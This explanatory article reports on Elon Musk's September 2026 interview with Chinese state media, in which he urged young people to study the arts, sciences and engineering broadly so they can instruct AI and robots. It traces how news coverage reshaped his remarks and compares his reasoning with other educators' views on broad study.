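# Elon Musk's September 2026 advice to young people: study arts, sciences and engineering for a future with AI and robots

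## What Musk said in September 2026, and where

In a September 2026 interview with China Media Group, China's state broadcaster, Elon Musk advised young people to study as widely as possible across the arts, sciences and engineering, so that they would know what to ask of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He also predicted high incomes for everyone and said it was not clear to him that money would matter in future. News outlets in China and the West repeated these remarks, and several reworded the advice in ways that affect its meaning.

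Musk runs SpaceX, a rocket company that also builds AI systems, and Tesla, a carmaker that is also developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Humanoid robots have roughly human bodies and do physical tasks that people do. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* describes Musk's bet that Tesla's future growth will come more from these robots than from cars.

### Publication in China and abroad

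China Media Group recorded the interview at Tesla's engineering headquarters in California, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tells Young People to Study Broadly* (2026). The group is the parent of China Central Television (CCTV), whose business channel, CCTV Finance, published the first excerpts on Wednesday 23 September. The interview must have been recorded slightly before 23 September, the date Chinese reports give for it, because the Chinese business outlet Yicai posted a news item about the excerpts, 第一财经's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (2026), at 09:37 that day, when it was still the evening of 22 September in California.

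The full video and a Chinese transcript followed on Saturday 26 September. By then China's president, Xi Jinping, had just finished a state visit to the United States. China Media Group's Hindi-language service, CRI (2026), ran its own account the same day, beside headlines about the end of the visit.

The first English reports gave little attention to education. On 23 September, the Singapore news site AsiaOne led with politics in *Musk praises Xi as great leader in interview with Chinese state television* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times led with Tesla's Shanghai factory and left out the education advice in *Musk calls Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory a gem, credits Chinese team for success* (2026). The American business magazine Fortune brought the advice to Western readers on 28 September, when Preston Fore's *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (2026)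 quoted the advice and the remark about money in Musk's own English. Two editions of International Business Times published similar articles over the next two days.

One of these, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Money Might 'Not Even Matter'* (2026), gives the release date as 25 September, a day earlier than Fore does. China Media Group most likely released the material in stages. On the evening of Friday 25 September, the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网 had already republished a write-up by CCTV's news service as *央视专访马斯克 回应中国市场、人工智能等热点问题* (2026).

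Musk discussed many subjects besides education. AsiaOne reported that he called Xi a "great leader" under whom China had "prospered immensely". He credited the success of the Shanghai factory to its Chinese staff and called the plant "a gem". Global Times puts the factory's output at more than 4.5 million vehicles, over 45 percent of all the cars Tesla has made. Musk also praised Chinese AI models and urged people to visit China. Recalling a high-speed train journey from Beijing to Xi'an, he advised travellers to look out of the window and leave their phones alone. The train anecdote comes from the summary that CCTV's website posted on the first afternoon, 央视网's *央视财经专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (2026), which put the education advice last, after the travel tips.

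### The remark about money

Musk expects at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, and he described them looking after elderly parents, minding children and tutoring pupils one to one. He argued that robots and AI together would produce more goods and services than people could consume. He calls that time an "age of abundance", and said that anyone who wants a castle, for example, will have robots to build it.

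Musk then predicted "effectively universal high income", by which he means that everyone will be able to afford plenty without needing to work. He adapted the phrase from universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen that covers necessities. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that a benign future would bring universal high income rather than basic income, with no shortage of goods or services. In July 2026 The Economist's interviewer asked him how people would make a living in such a world. According to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026), he again answered universal high income, and suggested that the Treasury could issue cheques.

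Musk then said "it's not clear to me that money will even matter in the future", which most of the Western headlines picked up. He was repeating to a Chinese audience an idea he had been voicing for some time. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, science fiction set in a society without scarcity, and remarked that "in those books, money doesn't exist". He guessed that the real world would eventually go the same way if AI continued to improve.

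### The question about young people, and his answer

Musk gave the education advice close to his remarks on abundance. The interviewer asked how young people can realise their worth and avoid falling behind. Musk recommended "as broad-based education as possible", including arts and sciences, engineering and "wide-general knowledge". He pointed to his own studies in physics and business at the University of Pennsylvania, a remark that International Business Times reports and the Chinese transcript omits.

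Musk's reason was that people who want something from a robot have to know what to ask for, and for that "you need to be able to formulate the question". He said that the wider their general knowledge, the better they will formulate it, and that this is "what they call prompt engineering".

A prompt is the instruction or question a person gives an AI system. Prompt engineering means wording prompts carefully to get better results. The Wikipedia article *Prompt engineering* defines it as structuring ordinary-language inputs so that a generative AI model (one that produces text, images or other material) returns a specified output. The term spread after chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived and, as Fore explains, users noticed that the phrasing of a request affected the quality of the reply. For a while companies hired people as "prompt engineers", but the title has since become less common.

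Musk used the term more loosely than this, to include working out what one wants and conveying it to a machine, even a humanoid robot. "You've got to convey your wishes to the robot," he said, adding that there would be a great many robots, though he conceded that this sounded crazy. According to CCTV's summary, he thinks one person might direct hundreds or thousands of physical robots and software agents, or even tens of thousands.

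### How the remarks changed in retelling

Musk spoke in English, so the English quotations are a better guide to what he said than the Chinese versions, which are all translations. The state broadcaster that translated his words also chose the first excerpts. Fore and International Business Times quote the main sentences almost identically, but their punctuation differs at one point. Fore puts a dash before "wide-general knowledge", which makes the phrase a summary of the list before it, while International Business Times uses a comma, which makes it one more thing to study. The recording allows either reading, and the advice is much the same in both.

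The sentence about money was quoted less accurately. Musk said it was "not clear" that money "will even matter", but Fortune's headline puts the words 'not even matter' in quotation marks. The headline also includes the word "might", so it keeps roughly the right degree of doubt, and only the quotation is wrong. IBTimes UK repeated the misquotation the next day.

The Chinese transcript departs further from the English. In it, Musk predicts that the meaning of money will gradually fade, whereas in English he was unsure whether money would matter at all. A reader of only the Chinese text would credit him with more confidence than he expressed. International Business Times falls between the two versions, since its opening paragraph has Musk saying that money "may lose its meaning".

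Western outlets also gave the advice a narrower audience. Fortune and IBTimes UK wrote in their headlines that Musk was addressing "Gen Z", usually defined as people born from about 1997 to 2012, who are roughly 14 to 29 in 2026. The interviewer had asked about young people in general, and Musk began his reply with "My recommendation for education", without naming a generation. International Business Times pointed out that the remarks were circulating as advice for Generation Z although he had framed them as a general recommendation. The label fits the advice rather badly in any case, because the older members of Gen Z finished choosing what to study some years ago and many children who have yet to choose are too young to belong to it.

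A second addition concerns specialisation. Fore paraphrases the advice as telling young people not to narrow their education too early, and IBTimes UK says much the same beneath its headline. This is a reasonable inference from a recommendation of breadth, but the sentence Fore then quotes doesn't mention when to specialise, or whether to. Someone could follow the quoted advice and still train for a single profession, provided they kept reading outside it.

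Chinese coverage focused on a different part of Musk's answer. On the morning of 23 September, Yicai ran a headline saying that knowing how to ask questions would be the most important thing in future. Within a few hours the technology desk of Phoenix, a large Chinese news site, had published nearly the same words in 凤凰网科技's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (2026), and a Hong Kong business channel had a Cantonese equivalent in Now財經台's *馬斯克:AI時代最緊要「識提問」* (2026). Musk does not rank asking questions first in the transcript, and the short texts beneath the headlines report only that he recommended broad study and linked wide knowledge to asking good questions. The Yicai and Phoenix headlines are so alike that they probably have a common origin, perhaps the title of a CCTV Finance clip. CCTV's own website used a more faithful subheading: the wider a person's knowledge, the better that person is at asking questions.

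Social media simplified Musk's remarks further. On 24 September, 新浪财经's *马斯克提醒要学会提问AI* (2026), a post on Sina, another Chinese portal, carried one hashtag about Musk reminding people to learn to ask AI questions and another about how hard AI prompts are to write. The text of the post repeats the familiar summary and doesn't mention that difficulty.

These headlines reverse the emphasis of Musk's advice, which was to study broadly and so learn to ask good questions. A reader of the Chinese headlines could conclude that he was telling young people to practise asking questions, perhaps by taking a course in writing prompts. Fortune came close to doing the same in English. Its article's browser-tab title ends with Musk telling Gen Z to "learn to prompt robots" and omits the arts, sciences and engineering.

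The Chinese summaries changed the advice in two smaller ways. Where Musk said "arts and sciences", they have a phrase that means the humanities and arts, alongside science and engineering. In English, "arts" can mean painting and music or, in the American university expression, a much wider group of subjects that includes history and philosophy. The Chinese translator chose the wider sense, probably rightly, since Musk also asked for general knowledge. The other change is in the reason he gave. Musk spoke of knowing "what to ask the robots for", which means deciding what one wants. In 央视网's version, people who want to give robots instructions must learn to organise their questions, which is closer to learning to express oneself.

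Below its summary of the interview, 凤凰网科技 also added earlier predictions by Musk, including that AI could surpass human developers at programming as early as 2027 and that it would do all digital work by the end of that year. The article marks these as previous statements, but readers who missed the marker would have thought that Musk told young people to study engineering and said in the same interview that AI could soon outperform software engineers.

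## Musk's argument for studying widely

Musk explained his education advice in only a few sentences, so listeners had to supply part of the reasoning. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines that can do almost anything a person might want will become plentiful.
2. What the machines do for a person will then depend on what that person asks for.
3. To ask well, a person has to be able to formulate the question.
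4. People can ask only for things they can conceive of.
5. General knowledge widens what a person can conceive of and put into words, so people with the widest knowledge will make the best requests.

Musk stated most of this himself. He expects a billion humanoid robots within ten years, and in the Chinese transcript he suggests there may be ten billion within 15 years and a hundred billion within 20. He said that AI will be eager for requests of every kind and able to fulfil them at once. He also said that people will need to formulate the question, and he linked this to wide knowledge.

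The argument depends on the claim that people can ask only for what they can conceive of, because someone who knows very little can still express a simple wish clearly. Musk did not make that claim in the interview, but he came close in November 2025, in a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur and podcaster Nikhil Kamath (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Describing a world with advanced AI and robots, he said that "if you can think of it, you can have it". Taken literally, this makes imagination the only limit on what people get. But he was talking about abundance, which he has predicted for years, and he drew no conclusion from it about what to study.

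The argument also needs a reason to prefer wide knowledge to deep knowledge. Musk didn't give one, but one could be built from another remark he made to Kamath. He said that he could never learn every field that goes into a rocket because one lifetime is too short, so it takes a group of people to make one. Each of them knows some part of the rocket thoroughly. If machines supplied that thorough knowledge, the person directing them would no longer need to be an expert in any one part, but would still need wide knowledge of which parts exist and roughly what is possible with each.

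Finding out whether wide knowledge gets people better results from AI would take experiments, but an example can clarify the claim.

### Asking for a castle

Musk used his example of a castle built by robots to answer the interviewer's question about how society could prevent a few technology giants from monopolising resources. He said there would be far too many robots for anyone to hoard. He didn't discuss what the castle's owner would need to know.

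Suppose someone tells a team of robots to build a castle, without giving any details. The instruction doesn't specify where the castle should stand, what should hold it up, where the rainwater should go, how warm the rooms should be, what style the owner likes or what the building is for. The robots could fill the gaps by guessing, and the owner would quite possibly get the castle from children's picture books, with grey towers and battlements.

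The purpose of the building matters most because it settles many of the other questions, and history is the best guide to it. Edward I of England built castles in north Wales in the late thirteenth century to hold down a country he had conquered. Their thick walls and narrow openings are good for defence but make the rooms dark. Ludwig II of Bavaria began Neuschwanstein in 1869 as a private retreat, and he gave it central heating and rooms full of scenes from medieval legend. Someone who knows about both kings knows that a castle can be a fortress or a rich man's fanciful home, and can say which to build. History also provides specific ideas. The Romans warmed their floors by passing hot air underneath, and a person who has read about this might ask for warm stone floors instead of a fireplace in every room.

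Engineering shows the drawbacks of each choice. A hilltop has the best view but also the most wind, and someone has to get water up there. Solid rock will carry heavy masonry, while soft clay may sink unevenly and crack the walls. A moat looks right but keeps water close to the foundations, so the lower rooms may be damp without careful drainage. Thick stone walls take a long time to warm up, which is a nuisance in a home used only at weekends. The owner doesn't have to calculate any of this, but only needs to know that clay, moats and cold stone can cause problems, and to ask about them.

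Studying art and architecture helps with style. A person who can tell Romanesque buildings from Gothic ones can ask for round arches and small windows, or for pointed arches and tall windows, and knows that the tall windows will let in more light. Someone who has looked at many buildings is also more likely to know what they like, which is hard to learn any other way.

An obvious weakness of the example is that a capable robot could ask the owner the necessary questions, as an architect does with clients, few of whom arrive with a drainage plan. The robot could find out how many people will live in the castle, explain the problems with moats and show the owner some Gothic windows. Wide knowledge therefore helps most when the robot acts on the first request, and less when it discusses the request first.

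### How much a person can tell a machine

Another remark in the September interview bears on the argument, although Musk did not link it to education. When asked which new fields he would add to his list of the most important technologies, he talked about Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and about how slowly people pass information to machines. He said that human output peaks at about 100 bits per second, where a bit is a single yes or no, and that computers exchange trillions of bits per second.

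At 100 bits per second, a person could convey 6,000 bits in a minute, or about 750 characters of plain text. That is enough for a paragraph describing a castle, but far too little for its plans. If people can tell machines so little, they need words that convey a lot, and they get those words from knowledge. Musk made a similar point to Kamath while recommending a podcast on the history of English. He said a large vocabulary allows "higher bandwidth communication" because a single word can replace a sentence. For example, "concentric castle" means a castle with one ring of walls inside another, and a robot that can interpret the term needs no further explanation.

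Together, the two remarks suggest another reason to study widely, because doing so teaches people compact ways to say what they want. This inference combines interviews held ten months apart, and Musk didn't draw it himself. His remedy for slow communication was an implant, and a good enough implant would make well-chosen words less important.

The same figures weaken part of his argument. Musk estimated that people take in information at a megabit per second or more, mainly through their eyes, though he acknowledged that the number is disputed. That is about 10,000 times his figure for output. A person could therefore look through twenty pictures of castles and point to one much faster than they could describe the right castle. Choosing well among pictures takes taste and judgement, which a broad education may improve, but it doesn't take much skill at formulating questions.

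### Why learn anything in advance?

Musk's other predictions are a more serious problem for his argument. In the same interview, he said that the robots he expects to tutor children will find other work for themselves once they have done everything people want. He had told Kamath much the same, adding that AI would eventually run out of things to do for people because human wants have a limit. If robots can teach so well, a person who wants a castle could learn about castles that afternoon, without having studied history and engineering years earlier. And if machines can satisfy every human want, people may not need to be good at expressing what they want.

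One answer is that people don't look up what they have never heard of. Musk told Kamath that the most important questions are probably the ones "we don't even know to ask", though he was talking about the universe. A good tutor would raise such questions unprompted, but the pupil still has to care about them. Musk made this point in January 2026 on Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he called AI an "infinitely patient" teacher but conceded that Grok, his own company's chatbot, "can't make you want to learn". Studying many subjects early might give people the interests that lead them to ask a robot about castles. This seems a better defence of broad study than the one he gave in September, because it doesn't depend on how well people word their requests.

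Musk's own forecasts imply that wording is the skill AI threatens most. He predicts that AI will do all digital work by the end of 2027, and he excludes only physical work, which he calls "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal's *AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by 2027 end* summarizes his remarks and lists writing and design among the fields he had in mind. A prompt is a piece of writing, so if he is right, AI will soon write prompts better than people do. Fore noted in his article on the September interview that careful wording already matters less because AI has become better at understanding ordinary language.

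Musk's forecasts about programming are just as bold. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported in June 2026 that he thought traditional coding might be dead by the end of the year. In the forecast that Phoenix printed beside the education advice, he compared AI's future skill at coding to that of Stockfish, a chess program that reliably beats the best human players. These forecasts are a good reason not to train only as a programmer. His advice to study engineering is consistent with them, because he recommended it, along with the arts and sciences, as a way of knowing what to ask for rather than as a way to find work as an engineer.

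A comparison Musk made on the January podcast is harder to reconcile with his September advice. He recalled that firms once filled whole buildings with people who did sums by hand, and said that one laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms all of them. He argued that a spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand could not compete with one calculated entirely by computer, and that companies run entirely by AI would likewise "demolish" the others. Yet in September he imagined many companies in which one person directs hundreds or thousands of machines. By his own reasoning, that person would be like a hand-calculated cell, and the company would lose to a rival run entirely by AI.

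The best reply to all this is that people must still decide what they want and judge what they are offered. The castle is for its owner, so the owner is not just a slow step in producing it. An AI might guess the owner's wishes accurately, and even propose something the owner would never have thought of, but the owner still has to accept or refuse it. The choice between a fortress and a fantasy also has no correct answer that a more intelligent machine would be better at finding. What people want depends on what they know. Someone who has never heard chamber music has no wish for it that an AI could detect. A robot could play them some, but it would then be choosing what they come to want.

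This reply defends studying history and the arts better than it defends studying engineering, because history and the arts help people decide what they want, while engineering is mostly about how to get it. If robots become as capable as Musk expects, they will build castles that don't leak, even for owners who don't understand drainage. Until then, someone has to notice when a machine makes a mistake, and knowing a little engineering is very useful for that. The case for engineering is therefore strongest while machines are powerful but not yet reliable, and it weakens as Musk's predictions come true.

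The reply also suits customers better than workers. Knowing what kind of castle one wants only partly answers the interviewer's question about how young people can avoid falling behind. Musk's answer assumes that things go well. He put the chance of a prosperous future at 90 percent and the risk that machines replace people at 10 percent. If machines did replace people, skill at making requests would presumably be of little help.

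### What Musk said about education before

Musk's advice may surprise people who know him as a critic of universities. At the Satellite 2020 conference, he said that college was "basically for fun" and for proving that students could do their chores, but not for learning. Fore (2026) recalled the remark in *Elon Musk thinks college is 'basically for fun'* and added that Musk called it "absurd" for employers to require a degree. Musk said Tesla looked for "exceptional ability" instead. In another talk, transcribed without a date in GoTranscript's *Elon Musk on Education* (2024), he said that there was no need for a college degree or even for high school. He acknowledged that a degree from a great university might be a sign of talent, but noted that Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and Steve Jobs had never graduated from college.

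*Elon Musk blasts obsolete education system for failing to reach kids* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Musk, in a May 2024 discussion with the financier Michael Milken, said a teacher in front of a board is the wrong way to teach. Musk thought children should take an engine apart and learn along the way what screwdrivers and wrenches are for. He said schools tend to offer a course on screwdrivers and a course on wrenches, and children forget both because they can't see the point. He compared teachers to vaudeville performers before cinema, local entertainers who could not have competed with a Batman film by Christopher Nolan.

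Musk's advice to study widely is consistent with these criticisms, which were about colleges, degrees and classroom methods. In September he recommended broad knowledge without saying where to get it. But the engine example suggests he would want people to learn subjects by working on a problem that requires them. The objection to courses on screwdrivers and wrenches would also apply to a timetable of unconnected lessons in history, engineering and art. Pupils who tried to design a castle would need all three subjects and would see why. They would also learn each thing when they needed it, which makes it less clear why anyone should acquire general knowledge beforehand.

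Musk has also criticised specialised study. On the January podcast he doubted that most doctoral research leads to anything useful, though he said it may add a leaf to the tree of knowledge. He had planned a doctorate at Stanford on storing energy for electric cars, but put it off a few days into his first term. On the same podcast, the personal finance site Moneywise reported, he agreed that medical school was "pointless", because he expected that within three years Tesla would have more robots that were great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. In older advice on Farnam Street, a blog about learning and decision-making, he recommended thinking of knowledge as a "semantic tree" and understanding the fundamentals first. Broad study in this sense means learning the main principles of many subjects rather than collecting facts about them.

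Musk's own degrees are broader than most, but not as broad as the study he recommends. He spent two years at Queen's University in Canada before moving to the University of Pennsylvania, where he took a dual degree in physics and economics. He also mentioned Wharton, the university's business school, which probably explains why some accounts say he studied business. Physics and economics are very different subjects, but both rely heavily on mathematics, and neither belongs to the arts. He seems to have acquired the rest of his general knowledge by reading. The career of one exceptionally successful man is weak evidence of what broad study would do for other people.

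Musk drew on his own reading for the advice he gave in December 2021 to Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who interviews scientists and business leaders. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he encouraged young people to read many books, talk to people in different occupations and "learn a little bit about a lot of things". He had read through an encyclopedia as a boy and suggested that others try a condensed one, skipping whatever bored them. His reason then, which was unrelated to robots, was that people can't know what interests them until they have looked around. He also said they should try to find work that they are good at and enjoy. Telangana Today's *Elon Musk advices young people to learn as much as possible* (2022) had passed the advice on to Indian readers by New Year's Day.

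By the time he spoke to Kamath in November 2025, Musk had come to doubt that work would be needed at all. Kamath asked whether young people should still go to college. Musk said college was a reasonable way to be around people of one's own age, but that the skills would probably be unnecessary in a "post work society". He said it was fine to study something out of interest, and recommended what the transcript records as "the Austin sciences". This is evidently a mishearing of "arts and sciences", the wording in Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk Says College Isn’t Necessary in the Age of AI*. When Kamath asked whether college was too general, Musk said no, and that those who go should learn as much as possible across a wide range of subjects. He gave no practical reason for this. He said his older sons agreed that AI would probably make their skills unnecessary but wanted to go to college anyway.

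He was even less enthusiastic about college in January 2026, when he told Diamandis that it wasn't clear to him why anyone would be there except for the social experience. He said his children at college recognised that they could learn just as much on their own and would learn more in a job.

Musk's recommendation of broad study was at least about five years old when he repeated it to Chinese viewers. This time he gave a new reason, that people will need general knowledge to instruct robots. Even this reason has a precedent in his fondness for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel in which a giant computer calculates that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Musk told both Fridman and Kamath that the moral is that questions are harder than answers. He was then discussing how humanity might come to understand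 the universe. In September 2026 he applied the same idea to instructing robots, which gave young people a practical reason to study widely. Ten months earlier, he had told Kamath that the skills they learned at college would probably be unnecessary.

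## Others who recommend broad study, and their reasons

Several educators and business leaders also recommended broad study in 2026, or told students to learn to ask better questions, most of them before Musk's interview. Their reasons differ from his. Most assume that people will keep competing for paid work, and some think education has a value that doesn't depend on AI.

### Replies to the September remarks

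By early December 2026, ten weeks after the first excerpts, no educator or prominent commentator seems to have published a direct reply to the advice in English or Chinese. In China, Yicai and Sina passed on the state broadcaster's summary without adding a teacher's opinion.

Musk's forecasts about jobs have provoked more argument. In *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, Robertson (2026) responded to his claim that within ten years AI and robots would do every job much better than any human, arguing that people have three things his machines never will. Robertson was writing in August, before Musk gave this advice, and asked what people would do with their free time rather than what they should study.

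Musk's education advice was perhaps too familiar to need a reply. In May, the Irish Times opinion column *Humans may be on the way out* (2026) had already said that the technology industry was starting to value the humanities after decades of dismissing them as useless.

On 14 October, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published *面对AI，如何成为会提问的人* (2026), a roundtable on how people can become good at questioning AI. Hualong, a news site in Chongqing, republished it that morning. The roundtable never mentions Musk, but readers could easily mistake the Hualong version for a local commentary on his remarks, because Chinese headlines about him had emphasized the same skill three weeks earlier. It is the third article in a series of four on AI in education, and it begins with a student who has spent all of university surrounded by AI models. The headlines may have influenced the choice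 of subject, but nothing in the article suggests they did.

### Learning to ask good questions

One participant in the roundtable, Xiao Yanghua, who teaches computing at Fudan University in Shanghai, had tested his students on asking questions. In last term's exam, each student had to write ten questions intended to make three AI models give wrong answers. Students scored higher the more questions the models got wrong, and earned more for defeating a stronger model. Fifty students got at least one wrong answer from a model, and four wrote questions on which some of the models scored zero. The article doesn't give the number of students who took the exam, so fifty could be nearly all of them or a small minority.

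Xiao required students to be able to solve their own questions and know the right answers. He said that asking good questions is an advanced ability that rests on understanding, and that a good question has clear constraints and a complete chain of reasoning. His students therefore needed detailed knowledge of data mining, and wide reading about castles would not have helped them. The exam rewarded questions that make AI fail, whereas Musk's castle owner wants the robots to succeed. But the owner also benefits from knowing where the robots are likely to go wrong, and Xiao's results suggest that this takes detailed knowledge of one field as well as general knowledge.

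Musk assumes that people who know a lot will ask good questions. In *Students are trained to answer questions*, an essay for the American education news site The Hechinger Report, Nath (2026) argued in November that schools rarely teach students how to ask questions. Nath agrees with Musk that knowing what to ask matters more as answers become easier to get, but wants schools to teach students how to think rather than what to think, with more attention to curiosity, reasoning and judgement. A student who knows a lot could still be bad at asking questions if years of exams had rewarded only answers.

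One teacher's account of her own lessons gives Nath some support. Donna Paul could always expect her primary school pupils to ask "Is this right?" In *Coaching Elementary Students to Ask Thoughtful Questions*, Paul (2026) describes five activities she used to get better questions, beginning with "question storming", a variation on brainstorming. She found that pupils need practice at asking questions, as they do with any other skill. This fits common experience, since plenty of knowledgeable people ask dull questions and small children, who know very little, ask excellent ones.

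Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to Musk's reasoning. *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a conference earlier in the year that the important thing is "knowing the right questions to ask" and having a sense of what might happen when ideas from different disciplines are combined. He expects degrees that involve synthesis across many subjects to become more relevant, and he advises young people to avoid "rote programming". The article appeared on 19 September, four days before the first excerpts from Musk's interview.

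However, Musk uses "question" to mean a request, such as asking a robot for a castle, while Clark seems to mean a question worth investigating that nobody can answer yet. Clark said that his literature degree had taught him history and "the kind of stories that we tell ourselves about the future", and that this proved extremely relevant to AI. It presumably helped him think about what AI might do to society. That is a different skill from telling a chatbot what to do, which someone can do well without having interesting ideas.

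Valerie Capers Workman, formerly Tesla's vice president of people, gave advice in April that sounds even more like Musk's. Fore reported that she told a conference at California State University, San Bernardino, that graduates should treat prompt engineering "like a second language", and that those with the best questions would win the decade. But her reason was money. She predicted that people who instruct AI well would "outearn and outperform everyone else in the room". Higher pay would be a poor reason to learn anything in a future where money doesn't matter, and the prediction can't hold for everyone if they all follow her advice.

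In the People's Daily roundtable, Cao Peijie, who directs digital education research at a Chinese national institute, compared job applicants who call themselves proficient with AI to those who listed office software ten years ago. He thinks being able to use AI is only a basic requirement, and that applicants stand out by solving complex problems with it and judging independently.

Workman gave a separate reason for studying the liberal arts, the American term for a broad education in the humanities, sciences and social sciences. She called subjects such as history and English the "source code" for emotional intelligence, ethical reasoning and other abilities "that machines will never have". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has similarly argued that the humanities will matter more than ever because AI models are already very good at science and engineering.

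Choosing a degree because machines can't do what it teaches is riskier than it looks, since machines may learn to do it during the graduate's career. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Musk's forecasts, which leave very little that machines can't do. Musk himself recommends the arts because he thinks people will need them to work out what they want from AI, and that reason doesn't depend on AI being unable to do them.

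People also tend to recommend the education they had. Clark and Amodei both studied literature, and Musk has read widely since boyhood. In *The Value of the Fine Arts in the Age of AI*, Toor (2026) suggested in November that theatre departments may now have the most valuable teachers on campus. Toor, who teaches writing, joked that every good professor thinks their own discipline is the most important, or at least the most interesting, and that they are all wrong because hers is.

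### Combining two fields

John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, gave a more practical reason for breadth on the podcast TBPN, as Burleigh (2026) reported in June in *Stripe cofounder says Gen Z will need two college majors to compete*. He argued that someone who understands both software and marketing can now greatly improve a company's whole marketing funnel (the steps by which a stranger who sees an advertisement becomes a customer), doing work that would once have taken 20 people.

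Collison's example suggests that breadth is useful because it removes the need for two specialists to explain things to each other. In the past, a marketer who noticed that customers were giving up halfway through a purchase had to explain the problem to programmers, who might not see why it mattered, and then wait for them to fix it. If AI can write the code, a marketer who knows roughly what software can do may be able to fix the problem alone.

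In his quoted remarks, Collison didn't mention the two college majors in Burleigh's headline, so figures on what double majors earn are more relevant to her version of the advice than to his. He cited the late investor Charlie Munger, who thought a working knowledge of many disciplines was not hard to get. Collison added that people can now read the books or talk to their AI about them. This suggests that people could study broadly in their spare time, and it leaves open whether they need college to do so.

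Collison's advice is also narrower than Musk's, because he was describing people who know two fields well enough to work in both, while Musk recommended the broadest possible knowledge. Someone who knew a little about everything might have good ideas for the marketing funnel but would struggle to tell whether the AI's changes were good. Two participants in the People's Daily roundtable agreed with Collison on this. Xiao said that employers would most want people who combine professional ability with skill at applying AI, and that people with only one would be at a disadvantage. Cheng Fei, who runs an education company's AI learning business, expected the most competitive people to have depth in one profession and be able to solve problems across several.

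Another common reason for studying broadly is adaptability. Burleigh quotes Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, as saying that "metacognitive skills" such as flexibility will be very important. These are skills in managing one's own thinking, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. Musk's reason applies only if very capable machines arrive and then depend on people for instructions. The argument for adaptability doesn't require a correct forecast, because a flexible person is better off in almost any future in which people still work, including one where the robots arrive 30 years later than expected.

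### Education that is worth having for itself

All these reasons treat education as a means to something else. Li Peigen, an engineer and former president of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, went further in an article for Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In June the journal's website published a digest of it, *AI时代，教育何为？* ("What is education for in the age of AI?", 2026). Li wrote that technical training can make people "useful", but that they need the humanities, which are outside his own field, to become "whole". He said literature teaches people to sympathise and express themselves, philosophy stops them following others blindly, and history lets them see further.

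Li and Musk disagree about the value of general knowledge. Li says AI already holds vast knowledge, so knowledge alone no longer shows a person's ability. He blames dull classrooms on teachers who start from established conclusions instead of a problem. He gives the example of asking why water doesn't stick to a lotus leaf, which can make children curious about physics before they have learned any. On this view, asking questions leads to knowledge, whereas Musk thinks knowledge leads to questions. Both are probably right up to a point, because a good answer leads to more questions.

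Li also defends the humanities partly for their usefulness. He says they help people keep a clear head when algorithms recommend what to read and watch, and that they develop qualities AI can't easily copy. The second reason, like Workman's, assumes that machines will remain limited. Li's main claim, that education makes a person whole, doesn't depend on either reason. If it is right, education is still worth having when a robot can do everything that person can.

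The computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing gave a different account of what education is for. On 9 September, two weeks before Musk's interview, it published a report on what it calls general AI education, which means teaching everyone the basic ideas behind AI and its effects on society. This is a much narrower programme than Musk's. Its central aim is "cognitive autonomy" (认知自治), roughly the ability to think for oneself. A popular guide to the report, AI光影社's *清华AIGE红皮书解读（2）* (2026), describes someone who can use AI to understand a complicated world while still examining their own dependence on it. Musk wants people to know what instructions to give machines, but the Tsinghua report is at least as concerned with the information people get from them.

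The guide argues that general education should become the main form of public education, with professional training arranged more flexibly on top of it. It says modern schools came to concentrate on accumulating knowledge because books and teachers were scarce, employers wanted specialists, and exams measured correct answers more easily than good judgement. AI weakens the first reason and perhaps the second, but schools still use exams. The guide treats a 1945 Harvard report, *General Education in a Free Society*, as an early attempt to restore the balance by stressing clear thinking, communication, judgement and the weighing of values.

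The guide also gives a good reason to learn things in advance even if a machine can teach them on demand. What people look for, how they understand what they find and whether they believe it all depend, it argues, on what they already know. Musk's argument covers only what people look for. A castle owner who knows nothing about drainage also can't tell whether the robot's reassuring reply is true.

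The guide's comparison of writing to running is less convincing. Students should still write even though AI can write for them, just as people with cars still run because it is good for them. That is true, but many people with cars hardly run at all. If students learn to write only because it is good for them, many will presumably skip it unless schools insist.

The guide's second aim for education has no counterpart in Musk's advice. The guide says that to live together, people need shared knowledge and shared ways of handling disagreement, which include respecting evidence, giving reasons and separating facts from values. In Musk's castle example, only the owner's wishes count. In practice, the neighbours may object, and then everyone has to agree on where castles may stand and how high the towers can be. Broad knowledge would help them understand one another, which matters even if every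 robot does exactly what its owner asks.

The philosopher Judith Butler made a more general objection to defending the humanities by their usefulness. In *The Public Futures of the Humanities*, Butler (2022) argued that people who justify the humanities by showing how they serve other fields have already conceded that those fields matter more. For Butler, the humanities' own contribution is to preserve values that can't be reduced to usefulness or profit. Musk's advice is open to this objection because he recommended the arts as a way of getting better results from robots. His reason would no longer apply if robots came to understand vague requests perfectly, but Butler's still would.

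Arguments like Butler's have always had trouble justifying funding. In *The Practical Case on Why We Need the Humanities* (2020), a blog post, the historian Bret Devereaux accepts that literature and history bring joy and wisdom, and says this is why rich people with plenty of free time have so often studied them. But he calls joy and wisdom a weak defence of university departments, because the people who pay for the academic humanities mostly don't study them and may not want to fund someone else's enjoyment.

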